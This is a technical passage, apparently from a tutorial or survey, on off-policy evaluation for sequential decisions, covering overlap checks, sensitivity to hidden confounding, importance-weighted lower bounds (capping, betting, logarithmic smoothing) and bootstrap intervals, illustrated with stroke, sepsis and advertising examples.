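Overlap can be poor even when the horizon is short. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied blood-thinning treatment after stroke, with only two decisions per patient and six options. The effective sample size (ESS) was 93.6, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$, enough on its own to raise the average weight above 20 billion. Correct weights would almost never have an average that large, so the estimated behaviour probabilities must have been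 badly wrong for at least some patients.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that totals like these do not show where the overlap fails, and examines what the heavily weighted cases have in common. If they are all patients with kidney failure, for example, clinicians can judge whether the recorded treatment was a real alternative or a data error.

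### Overlap in states instead of whole trajectories

Importance sampling needs recorded trajectories that resemble the target policy's from beginning to end. Methods that use the Markov assumption can combine steps from different trajectories. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with a problem that has one state and two actions. In the ten-step example, suppose the state never changes and each reward depends only on the current action and lies between 0 and 0.1. The 1,000 trajectories contain about 5,000 uses of the first action. Ten times the average reward from those uses estimates the value of always taking that action, with a standard error of at most 0.007, even if no trajectory takes it at all ten steps.

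These methods need overlap in states and actions. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of the target policy's decisions, after discounting, that occur in state $s$ with action $a$, and let $\mu^D(s,a)$ be the corresponding share in the data. Overlap requires $\mu^D$ to be substantial wherever $\mu^\pi$ is.

This only works if the recorded state contains everything that affects later states and rewards. Suppose the only reward is 1, given at the end of a trajectory if the first action was taken ten times in a row. A policy that always takes that action then has a value of 1, but an analyst who still uses a single state would estimate about 0.002, with a narrow interval. Adding the length of the current run to the state makes the model correct, but only about one trajectory in 1,024 completes the run, so the overlap is as poor as it was for importance sampling.

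Rhee used FQE as the least problematic option when the weights failed. In that registry, however, 98.3% of the patient features were the same at both decisions, so there was little sequential structure for FQE to use. It still had to extrapolate wherever doctors rarely chose the treatment the policy recommends.

### A measure of overlap that the analyst can compute

With many states, counting visits to each is impossible, and analysts describe states and actions by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a measure of overlap for this case. They assume that the target policy's true value function is linear in the features, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. From $n$ recorded transitions, with next actions $a'$ drawn from the target policy, the analyst computes

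$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat A = \hat\Sigma - \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i \phi_i\,\phi(s'_i,a'_i)^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i r_i$$

and estimates $\hat\theta = \hat A^{-1}\hat b$. This method, called LSTDQ, solves directly for the function that FQE approaches in rounds. If $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector of the target policy's first decision, the estimated value is $\phi_0^\top\hat\theta$. The measure of overlap is

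$$\hat C = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat\Sigma\,\hat A^{-\top}\phi_0$$

Roughly, the terms with $\hat A^{-1}$ follow the target policy's average features through time, and $\hat C$ is large if they point in a direction that the data rarely contain. When each state-action pair has its own feature, it approaches

$$C = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu^D(s,a)}$$

as the dataset grows. In the one-state example this is $1^2/0.5 = 2$ for the deterministic policy and 1.25 for the softer one, whatever the horizon. The corresponding mean squared weights for whole trajectories were 1,024 and 9.3.

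Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$c\,\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Everything here can be calculated except $c$, a constant that the theorem does not specify. Take a discounted version of the one-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $V_{\max} = 1$, two features and 10,000 transitions. For the deterministic policy and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.32 times $c$. If $c$ is 1, the interval is the estimate ± 0.32. If it is 4, the margin exceeds the whole range of possible values. Another of their bounds removes the dependence on $d$, but it holds only above an unspecified sample size and has an unspecified remainder.

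An analyst can still use $\hat C$ to compare target policies or plan data collection, since the same bound requires twice as much data when $\hat C$ doubles. But $\hat C$ cannot show whether the value function is linear in the features, because it does not use the rewards. In the ten-in-a-row problem with a single state, $\hat C$ would be 2, which looks reassuring. The theorem also assumes that transitions are independent, but steps from the same patient are not independent.

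### Errors that an ordinary interval omits

Even with good overlap, an interval that accounts only for sampling error can miss the true value if the estimated behaviour probabilities are wrong. In the ten-step example, suppose the analyst estimates the probability of the first action as 0.45 instead of the true 0.50. Each step inflates the weight by a factor of 0.50/0.45, so over ten steps the estimated value of always taking that action is on average 2.9 times too high. Weighted importance sampling would cancel this error because all matching trajectories share it, but it would not cancel an error that varied with how ill the patient was.

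The environment may also have changed since the data were collected. Rhee excluded the stroke registry's patients from before 2018 because a new guideline that year had changed prescribing. If the drug in the earlier example now gives a 65% chance of survival instead of 75%, the target policy is worth 0.62, but the old records still give an interval around 0.70. Analysts can widen the interval to allow for the change if they are willing to assume a limit on its size. For example, if each of ten steps now turns out differently with probability at most 0.01, a whole trajectory differs with probability at most 0.10. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy's value can then move by at most 0.10 in either direction.

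*Hidden confounding*, in which something unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome, is harder to limit. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which actions have no effect. Half of the people have a hidden advantage and always end with a return of 1, and the others always end with 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. The decision-maker can see the advantage and takes the first action slightly more often when it is present, say with probability 0.586 rather than 0.414.

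After ten steps, 32 of every 33 people who always received the first action have the advantage. An analyst who estimates the behaviour probabilities from the recorded history would conclude that always taking that action is worth 0.97. In a million trajectories, about 2,450 take the first action at every step, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.007. The ESS is ample, so no check on the weights would reveal the problem.

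### Sensitivity analysis

Since the records can't show how strong hidden confounding is, *sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on its strength and computes every policy value consistent with that limit and the data. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much a hidden factor $u$ can change the odds of an action:

$$\frac1\Gamma \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

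$\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. In the drug example, clinicians treated 20% of patients, survival was 0.75 with the drug and 0.50 without it, and the target policy would treat 80%. Suppose now that the clinicians may not have chosen patients at random. With unlimited data, the possible values of the target policy are:

| Limit on confounding, $\Gamma$ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
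| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.88 |

More patients will not narrow these ranges. With a finite sample, both ends also have sampling error, so the reported interval must extend further.

The lowest value falls to 0.55, the clinicians' own result, at $\Gamma$ ≈ 1.88. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the *design sensitivity*. At this threshold, a hidden factor could move a patient's chance of getting the drug from 20% to as little as 12% or as much as 32%. The analyst can ask clinicians whether something missing from the chart could influence their decisions that much.

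The method of calculation matters too. In a sepsis simulator, Namkoong and colleagues compared policies with and without initial antibiotics when a hidden factor influenced only that first decision. A simple bound divides every positive return by $\Gamma$, and with it the comparison became inconclusive at 1.75. Their tighter method requires the adjusted outcomes to remain a valid probability distribution, and it supported the comparison up to 5.6. (Their $\Gamma$ compares two values of the hidden factor with each other, so it is not on the same scale as Kallus and Zhou's.)

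If a hidden factor can affect every decision, the uncertainty multiplies across steps, so a factor of 1.5 at each of ten steps becomes 57.7 overall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such bounds as uninformative beyond a handful of periods. Narrower bounds require further assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that earlier actions do not influence the hidden factors. In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) compute the worst case in each round of fitted Q-evaluation, assuming that the recorded states still form a Markov decision process despite the hidden factors. An unrecorded chronic illness may violate that assumption. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when a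 hidden factor persists over time.

A high sensitivity threshold doesn't rule out other errors. Rhee's policy at first appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), and an approximate calculation suggested that only very strong hidden confounding could explain the gain. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's reward the outcome predicted from their condition at admission, and the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Rhee attributes the original gain to information about illness severity in the reward.

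But subtracting something fixed at admission cannot change the true difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. A large change in the estimated difference suggests that the value model had not fully adjusted for severity. The comparison is imperfect because the new reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery. Still, any analyst can repeat this check, and a reliable estimate of the difference should barely change.

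### When not to report an interval

An analyst should set the stopping rules before seeing any value estimates. Some apply to particular methods, and others to any interval:

- **Too few useful trajectories.** Rhee uses a common threshold for importance sampling, an ESS of at least 10% of the sample. The softer ten-step policy just passes. A percentage alone is a poor rule for small datasets, since 10% of 50 trajectories is only five.
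- **An average weight far from 1.** For the softer policy, about 95% of datasets should give an average between 0.82 and 1.18. A result well outside that range suggests wrong behaviour probabilities or missing trajectories with large weights.
- **Missing state-action pairs.** If $\hat A$ is not invertible, or the target policy depends on actions that never occur in comparable states, a value model can only extrapolate.
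- **Estimators that disagree by more than the effect.** In Rhee's study, the doubly robust and FQE estimates of the improvement differed by 0.055, when the apparent improvement was 0.0069.
- **An impossible or implausible value.** An estimate that implies almost no deaths in intensive care needs an explanation before it gets an error bar.
- **Plausible confounding that reverses the decision.** The analyst can report the sensitivity range, but not the ordinary interval as if it were the whole uncertainty.

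When overlap is poor, Steier recommends holding off on deployment until more data are available. Another option is to evaluate a policy closer to the recorded decisions. Pei and colleagues did this at a second hospital by mixing the learned policy with the clinicians' estimated policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_b(a\mid s) + \lambda\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ on a preset list for which, at every time step, the ESS was at least 10 patients and at least 10% of the validation group, and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. They also limited the one-step ratios to between 1/20 and 20 by reducing $\lambda$ in individual states. None of these rules used the patients' outcomes.

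The softer policy in the ten-step example is such a mixture, with $\lambda = 0.5$, and its ESS is 107, compared with 1 for the deterministic policy. But an interval for the mixture applies only to the mixture's value, so a hospital that adopted the original policy could not rely on it. At the second hospital, Pei and colleagues' estimates were smaller, and the interval for the difference from the clinicians included zero.

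## Lower bounds from importance-weighted returns

The softer ten-step policy passes the overlap checks, since its 1,000 trajectories are equivalent to about 107 equally weighted ones. If the analyst also knows the behaviour probabilities, they can use the weighted returns $X_i = w_i G_i$ to compute a number that the policy's value very probably exceeds. The $X_i$ are independent, unbiased estimates of the policy's value, so the analyst needs a lower bound on their expected value. This is difficult because a few of the $X_i$ may be enormous. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) capped the large values before computing the bound.

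### Three standard bounds

A *concentration inequality* limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. Write $\bar X$ for the average of the $n$ weighted returns, $V$ for their sample variance, and $b$ for the largest value that a weighted return could take. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy value is at least

$$\bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{(Hoeffding)}$$

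$$\bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \quad \text{(empirical Bernstein)}$$

Both hold at any sample size, provided the trajectories are independent and every weighted return lies between 0 and $b$. The second uses the sample variance, so $b$ matters less as data accumulate: its term shrinks with $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The more familiar alternative is Student's t:

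$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of the t-distribution, 1.646 for 1,000 trajectories at a one-sided 95% level. This formula doesn't contain $b$ at all, but it assumes that the average $\bar X$ is normally distributed. That is only approximately true in a finite sample.

For the softer policy, $b$ is 57.7 when returns lie between 0 and 1, and the variance cannot exceed the mean squared weight, 9.3. With $V = 9.3$, the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Student's t bounds lie 2.23, 0.76 and 0.16 below the estimate. Hoeffding's bound is useless here because it is above zero only if the estimate exceeds 2.23. Empirical Bernstein is hardly better, since an estimate of 0.90 gives a lower bound of 0.14. Student's t gives 0.74, which could support a decision, but it assumes that the average is approximately normal when about one trajectory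 in a thousand has a weight of 57.7.

This skewness mostly makes lower bounds conservative. If the largest weights are missing from a dataset, the estimate is too low. If there are too many of them, the estimate is too high, but so is the sample variance, which lowers the bound. When 90% of trajectories succeed whatever the actions, a standard correction for skewness gives an error rate of roughly 1% for the t lower bound, instead of 5%, and roughly 9% for the corresponding upper bound. A simulation with a skewed gamma distribution in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) showed the same pattern for lower bounds. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the sample size grew to 2,000.

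### Capping the weighted returns

The procedure of Thomas and colleagues has four steps:

1. Rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply it by its importance weight.
2. Set aside a small random part of the trajectories and use it to choose a cap $c$.
3. In the remaining trajectories, replace each $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$.
4. Apply the empirical Bernstein formula to the $Y_i$, with $c$ in place of $b$, and report the result as a lower bound on the policy value.

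Capping can only reduce a value, so the mean of the $Y_i$ is at most the policy value, and any valid lower bound on that mean is also a valid lower bound on the policy value. Lowering the cap brings the bound closer to the capped average, but it also biases that average further downwards.

In the ten-step example, suppose again that 90% of trajectories succeed whatever the actions, so every policy is worth 0.90. The table uses 950 trajectories, with the other 50 set aside, and takes the averages and variances at their expected values:

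| Cap | Average after capping | Distance below it | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 6.4 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| None (57.7) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Trying every cap on the full dataset and reporting the highest bound makes an overestimate more likely, because each bound has its own chance of being too high and the highest is more likely to be one that is. The proof also assumes a fixed cap. If the cap depends on the same trajectories, the capped values are no longer independent, and the inequality doesn't apply. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data, so Thomas classes it as only approximate.

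For each possible cap, the procedure predicts the bound from the mean and variance of the capped values in the set-aside part, then keeps the cap with the highest predicted bound. The 2015 paper sets aside one-twentieth of the trajectories, and the dissertation one-fifth. In the example, setting aside one-fifth would lower the best bound from 0.56 to 0.54. One-twentieth is only 50 trajectories, though, and more than half of samples that size contain no weight of 19 or more, so they provide little information about where the cap should be.

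### Negative returns and missing actions

A return of −1 with a weight of 57.7 gives a weighted return of −57.7. Capping large positive values doesn't change this, so the empirical Bernstein formula would still have to allow for the full negative range. Raising large negative values to, say, −6 would limit the range but also increase the mean, so the result might no longer be a lower bound. The analyst therefore has to shift the returns to make them nonnegative before weighting them. In the loop diuretic study, where outcomes score from −100 to +100, adding 100 and dividing by 200 gives returns between 0 and 1. After computing the bound, the analyst reverses the rescaling.

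Non-negative returns also keep the lower bound valid without overlap, although it may be close to zero. If the behaviour policy never took an action that the target policy would take, trajectories with that action are missing from the data, and the weighted average omits their returns. Since those returns cannot be negative, the omission can only lower the average. In the deterministic version of the ten-step example, a dataset without a matching trajectory gives a lower bound of 0, which is correct but uninformative. An upper bound of 0 from the same data would be far too low.

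To get an upper bound, Thomas recommends reversing the returns before weighting them, so that $G$ becomes $1-G$. If $L'$ is a lower bound on the mean of $w(1-G)$, then $1-L'$ is an upper bound on the policy value. Reversing the returns after weighting would make the large values negative, and capping cannot help there. This upper bound also remains valid without overlap, because failures missing from the data can only lower $L'$ and so raise $1-L'$. In the dataset without a matching trajectory, the bound is 1, which is again correct but uninformative.

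### Results on mountain car and digital marketing

Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed for another. They used 100,000 simulated trajectories of up to 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed value was around 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. The 95% lower bounds were:

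- Hoeffding: −5,831,000
- empirical Bernstein without a cap: −129,703
- Anderson's inequality: 0.055
- empirical Bernstein with a cap: 0.154

Anderson's inequality did much better than the first two bounds because it uses the whole distribution of observed values and depends on the largest value observed, not the largest possible. But it requires all the data to come from a single behaviour policy, while the capped bound can combine data from several. The best cap was around 100, far below both the largest observed value and the largest possible one.

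Their second test modeled a decision a company might face. They built a simulator from records of a large company's website, where a program chooses between two classes of advertisement on each of up to 20 visits. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With two million simulated users under the old policy, the capped bound was 0.077, just enough to establish that the new policy was better. With five million, it rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million users.

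The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so two million users was a realistic number, but it is a lot of data for this comparison. If the variance of clicks per user is about equal to the mean, a live trial of the new policy on some 6,000 users would have had an 80% chance of giving a 95% lower bound above 0.0765. The importance-weighted bound needs millions more records, but it provides a guarantee before anyone sees the new policy.

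Thomas's dissertation has a second marketing case that needed less data. It used another company's records, trajectories of ten visits, and a version of importance sampling that weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447% per visit, compared with 0.432% for the existing policy. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%. The horizon, estimator, customers and policies all differed from the earlier case, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the smaller data requirement.

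In the dissertation's simulations, the guaranteed lower bounds almost never exceeded the true value. A 95% confidence level allows them to do so up to 5% of the time, so they are looser than necessary. The t bound's error rate was close to 5%. Bootstrapped importance sampling gave even tighter bounds, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Bounds from betting

Newer methods get closer to the t bound without assuming normality. One of them tests possible values of the mean by imagining a gambler who bets against them. To test whether the policy value could be as low as $\nu$, the gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction $s$ of the current wealth on each trajectory. Every dollar staked returns $X_i/\nu$, so after $n$ trajectories the wealth is

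$$W_n(\nu) = \prod_{i=1}^n \left(1 - s + s\,\frac{X_i}{\nu}\right)$$

If the policy value is $\nu$, each bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ dollars. At a 95% level, the analyst therefore rejects every $\nu$ for which the wealth exceeds 20 dollars. The lower bound is the smallest $\nu$ not rejected.

Researchers first developed these bounds for quantities with a known range, such as 0 to 1, where the gambler can bet in either direction. Weighted returns may have no practical upper limit, but if they are non-negative, the gambler can bet that the mean is higher than $\nu$ without risking negative wealth. The formula uses neither $b$ nor a cap.

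The analyst still has to choose the stake. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) spreads the initial dollar over all possible stakes. A simpler version of the method uses the stake that would have been best in hindsight and divides the resulting wealth by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$ as a penalty for choosing it after seeing the data. With 1,000 trajectories, the penalty is a factor of 56, so the best stake has to turn one dollar into about 1,120 dollars before the analyst can reject a value. In the ten-step example, this gives a lower bound of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the best cap.

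Ryu and colleagues prove that the distance between the bound and the true mean shrinks roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted returns divided by $\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the largest possible weight. Their experiments cover only single decisions, and they judged the bound by the policies it selected, not by its width or interval coverage.

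Betting bounds also hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. This would have helped in the marketing case, where Thomas and colleagues computed a bound after two million users, found the guaranteed improvement too small to justify the cost of deployment, and collected more data. Each of their bounds has at most a 5% chance of being too high, but the chance that at least one of several is too high can be larger. With a betting bound, that chance stays at or below 5% however often the analyst checks the result.

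### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the hard cap with a logarithm. In terms of non-negative returns, they estimate the policy value by

$$\hat J_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\ln(1+\lambda X_i)}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda > 0$ controls how strongly the method shrinks large values. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, a weighted return of 57.7 counts as 32.8, while one of 0.71 counts as 0.70.

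The proof of the lower bound is short. If the true mean is $\mu$, the product of the terms $1+\lambda X_i$ has an expected value of $(1+\lambda\mu)^n$, because the trajectories are independent. A non-negative quantity exceeds its expected value by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\left(\lambda \hat J_\lambda - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right) - 1\right]$$

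with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the betting bound for a gambler who always stakes $s = \lambda\nu/(1+\lambda\nu)$, so the two methods differ mainly in how they set the stake. The analyst has to fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data, and the choice matters. In the ten-step example, the bound is 0.57 for $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.72 for 0.032 and 0.70 for 0.1. Ryu and colleagues point out that the best setting depends on an unknown variance, and their method avoids the choice at the cost of the penalty.

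The table below lists the lower bounds for the softer policy, whose true value is 0.90. Results from individual datasets would differ from these by about a tenth.

| Method | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −1.33 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.14 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein, capped at 6.4 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Betting, with penalty | 0.66 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.72 | Yes |
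| Student's t | 0.74 | No |

Sakhi and colleagues found a similar advantage in experiments with single decisions. On one dataset, with 1,024 records, the gap between the bound and the true value was 21% of the true value for logarithmic smoothing and 55% for an empirical Bernstein bound with clipped weights. The Bernstein bound needed 8,192 records to reach 20%. Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bounds overall across about 500 combinations of datasets and policies. Sakhi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with many decisions to future work. But the proof above uses only the independence and non-negativity of the $X_i$, so the bound also applies when each $X_i$ is the weighted return of a whole trajectory.

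### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Companies that choose advertisements or recommendations usually retrain their policies as new data arrive, so each batch of records comes from a policy that depended on earlier batches. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) extends the bound to this case. The extended bound holds simultaneously for all rounds of retraining and covers both the newly learned policy and policies fixed in advance. To do this, it adds a term that grows as the learned policy moves away from a reference policy chosen before the data.

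*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) applies such bounds to programs that choose which language model answers a request. An operator might require that at least 95% of requests stay within a cost budget. The analyst can weight the requests that stay within budget and compute a lower bound on their share, or weight those that exceed it and compute an upper bound. With 32 candidate programs and a logging policy that chose uniformly among five models, the first approach needed about 26,700 records to certify a suitable program 90% of the time. The second needed 1,900 with an empirical Bernstein bound and 1,500 with a betting bound.

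The difference arises because few requests exceed the budget, so most of the weighted values are zero and their variance is small. But this approach requires a known limit on the weights, since an over-budget request with a very large weight might be missing from the data. The limit was 5 under uniform logging. When the logging policy explored uniformly only 20% of the time, the limit rose to 25 and the two methods needed 8,600 and 6,900 records.

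### When to use these bounds

These bounds suit advertising and model selection because each trajectory has few decisions and the software can record the probability of every action. They need no model of the environment and don't require the recorded state to be complete, provided the behaviour policy chose its actions using only recorded information. They are a good choice when a decision needs a guarantee that holds at the actual sample size. Jiang and Xie note that a purely asymptotic analysis hides the exponential dependence on the horizon, which often determines whether importance sampling is usable.

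The improved inequalities only delay this problem. If the softer policy's true value stays at 0.90 and the number of trajectories stays at 1,000, the logarithmic-smoothing bound falls from 0.72 at 10 steps to 0.57 at 20 and 0.27 at 40. For the deterministic policy, the bound is already close to zero at 10 steps.

The guarantee also fails if the behaviour probabilities are wrong. If the first action's probability were taken to be 0.45 instead of 0.50, as in the earlier example, the logarithmic-smoothing "lower bound" for the softer policy would be about 1.2, which is higher than any possible return.

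## Bootstrap intervals and when resampling fails

The bounds on weighted returns hold at any sample size, but they require an average of independent terms with known weights. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not produce such an average, and hospitals rarely log the behaviour probabilities needed to compute the weights. The bootstrap can handle both problems. It recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the dataset and uses the spread of the results to estimate the likely error. Unlike the bounds, it has no guarantee at every sample size, because bootstrap theory describes only what happens as the dataset grows.

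### The algorithm

Let $\hat J$ be the estimate from a dataset of $n$ units, which may be single transitions or whole episodes. For a 95% interval, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw $n$ units from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the whole estimator again on this resample to get $\hat J^*$, and record the error $\hat J^* - \hat J$.
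3. Repeat this many times and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors, $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$.
4. Report the interval from $\hat J - q_{0.975}$ to $\hat J - q_{0.025}$.

The idea is that a resample differs from the dataset roughly as the dataset differs from the population. If the resampled estimates tend to be higher than $\hat J$, then $\hat J$ is probably too high, and the subtraction moves the interval down.

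In the earlier ten-patient example, two of the three treated patients and four of the seven untreated patients survived. The direct method, this time with the drug in the model, estimates the target policy's value as 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 4/7 = 0.65. Over all possible resamples, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled estimates are 0.09 and 0.97. Subtracting 0.65 from these gives errors from −0.56 to 0.32, and subtracting those errors from 0.65 gives an interval from 0.33 to 1.21, even though a survival rate cannot exceed 1.

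The *percentile* interval reports the quantiles of the new estimates without the subtraction, here 0.09 to 0.97. The two versions agree when the errors are symmetric around zero. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026) tested both versions on a small simulated problem in *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, and the percentile version came closer to its nominal level. However, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) use the subtracting formula in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* and call it a percentile interval.

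The same resamples also give an interval for the difference in value between two policies. The analyst evaluates both policies on each resample and computes the difference, so the interval accounts for the correlation between the two estimates.

The main drawback of bootstrapping is computing time. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, train each neural network for a million steps, so 100 resamples would take 100 million steps. Even 100 resamples is not many, because the 2.5% quantile then depends on the two or three lowest estimates. Hao and colleagues save time by drawing each resample from a small random subset of the episodes and comparing its estimate with the one from that subset. With 10,000 episodes, a subset might contain only 100. They consider it relatively safe to use subsets larger than the square root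 of the number of episodes.

### What to resample

Researchers have used three kinds of unit:

| Unit | What each new dataset contains | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | Recorded single steps, drawn independently | States that satisfy the Markov assumption |
| Episode | Whole recorded episodes | Complete, independent episodes |
| New trajectory | Trajectories simulated from an estimated model | Markov states, and a known or estimated behaviour policy |

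Suppose one patient's record goes from state A through B to C, and another's goes from D through B to E. Resampling episodes can only repeat these two histories. Simulating from an estimated model can also produce A, B, E, because the model combines the transitions out of B from both records. This method can also use fragments of trajectories. The simulation has to follow the behaviour policy to imitate how the data arose. The analyst then evaluates the target policy on the simulated data as if they were real.

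Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, use "model-based bootstrapping" for a different method. They resample whole recorded trajectories, fit a model to each resample and simulate the *target* policy in that model. They take the 5% quantile of the resulting estimates as a 95% lower bound. In tests on a version of mountain car, with 400 datasets of each size, the bounds were tighter than those from bootstrapped importance sampling. They exceeded the true value much less often than the permitted 5%, except with only two trajectories.

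Part of that caution came from assuming that the car would stay where it was whenever a resample had no data for an action in some state. Mountain car subtracts a point for every step, so this assumption made the estimates pessimistic. In a task where standing still is safe, the same assumption could make them too high.

A model can also have errors that more data will not correct. In a second task, a point moves around cliffs according to linear equations, but Hanna and colleagues fitted a model that included squares and cubes of the state variables and omitted the variables themselves. As data accumulated, the lower bound settled too low. It could as easily have settled above the true value, and the bootstrap would not have revealed the error, because every resample produces a model with the same fault.

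Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped a weighted doubly robust estimator, which converges to the right value even if its model of the environment is wrong. In small datasets, the estimator is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. If the behaviour policy is better than the target policy, the lower bound on the target policy's value may therefore be too high. They consider this harmless when the only question is whether to replace the behaviour policy, because the bound should still be below the behaviour policy's value.

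### Why the bootstrap needs overlap

Hanna and colleagues offered no proof that their intervals reach the nominal level. Kostrikov and Nachum supplied one for the direct method with resampled transitions, under a strict condition on overlap. With $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu^D(s,a)$ again the shares of the target policy's decisions and of the data, there must be some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu^D(s,a) > \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } (s,a)$$

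If this holds and rewards are bounded, interval coverage approaches the nominal level, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

To see why overlap matters, suppose a hospital has a million records but only one treated patient, who survived. Untreated patients survive half the time, and the software uses a survival rate of 0.50 for any treatment it has no data on. The estimated value of treating 80% of patients is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Removing the treated patient's record lowers the estimate by 0.40, to 0.50, even though the other 999,999 records are unchanged.

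About 37% of resamples leave this patient out. The bootstrap errors are therefore −0.40 in 37% of resamples and nearly zero in the rest, which gives an interval from 0.90 to 1.30. If the drug's actual survival rate is 0.75, the true value is 0.70, well below the interval. The software's default produces the two clusters of errors, which provide no information about how well the drug works.

With a finite number of states and actions, the condition only requires each relevant state-action pair to have positive probability. The theorem therefore applies to this hospital, but its guarantee is of little use until the hospital has treated many more patients. Kostrikov and Nachum say the condition almost never holds with continuous states or actions.

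A bound on the ratio $\mu^\pi/\mu^D$, which other methods often assume, isn't enough for the bootstrap proof. In one counterexample, the data come from the target policy itself, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. From the starting state, the process moves to state $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k^2$, so some reachable states are arbitrarily rare. If one of these states is missing from the data, the estimate uses a default reward of 1 for it. Adding even an arbitrarily small amount of data about that state replaces the default with the true reward of 0, and the estimate jumps. Standard proofs of the bootstrap fail here because they require the estimate to change smoothly with the data, though the intervals may still be valid.

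### Small datasets, and two remedies with a price

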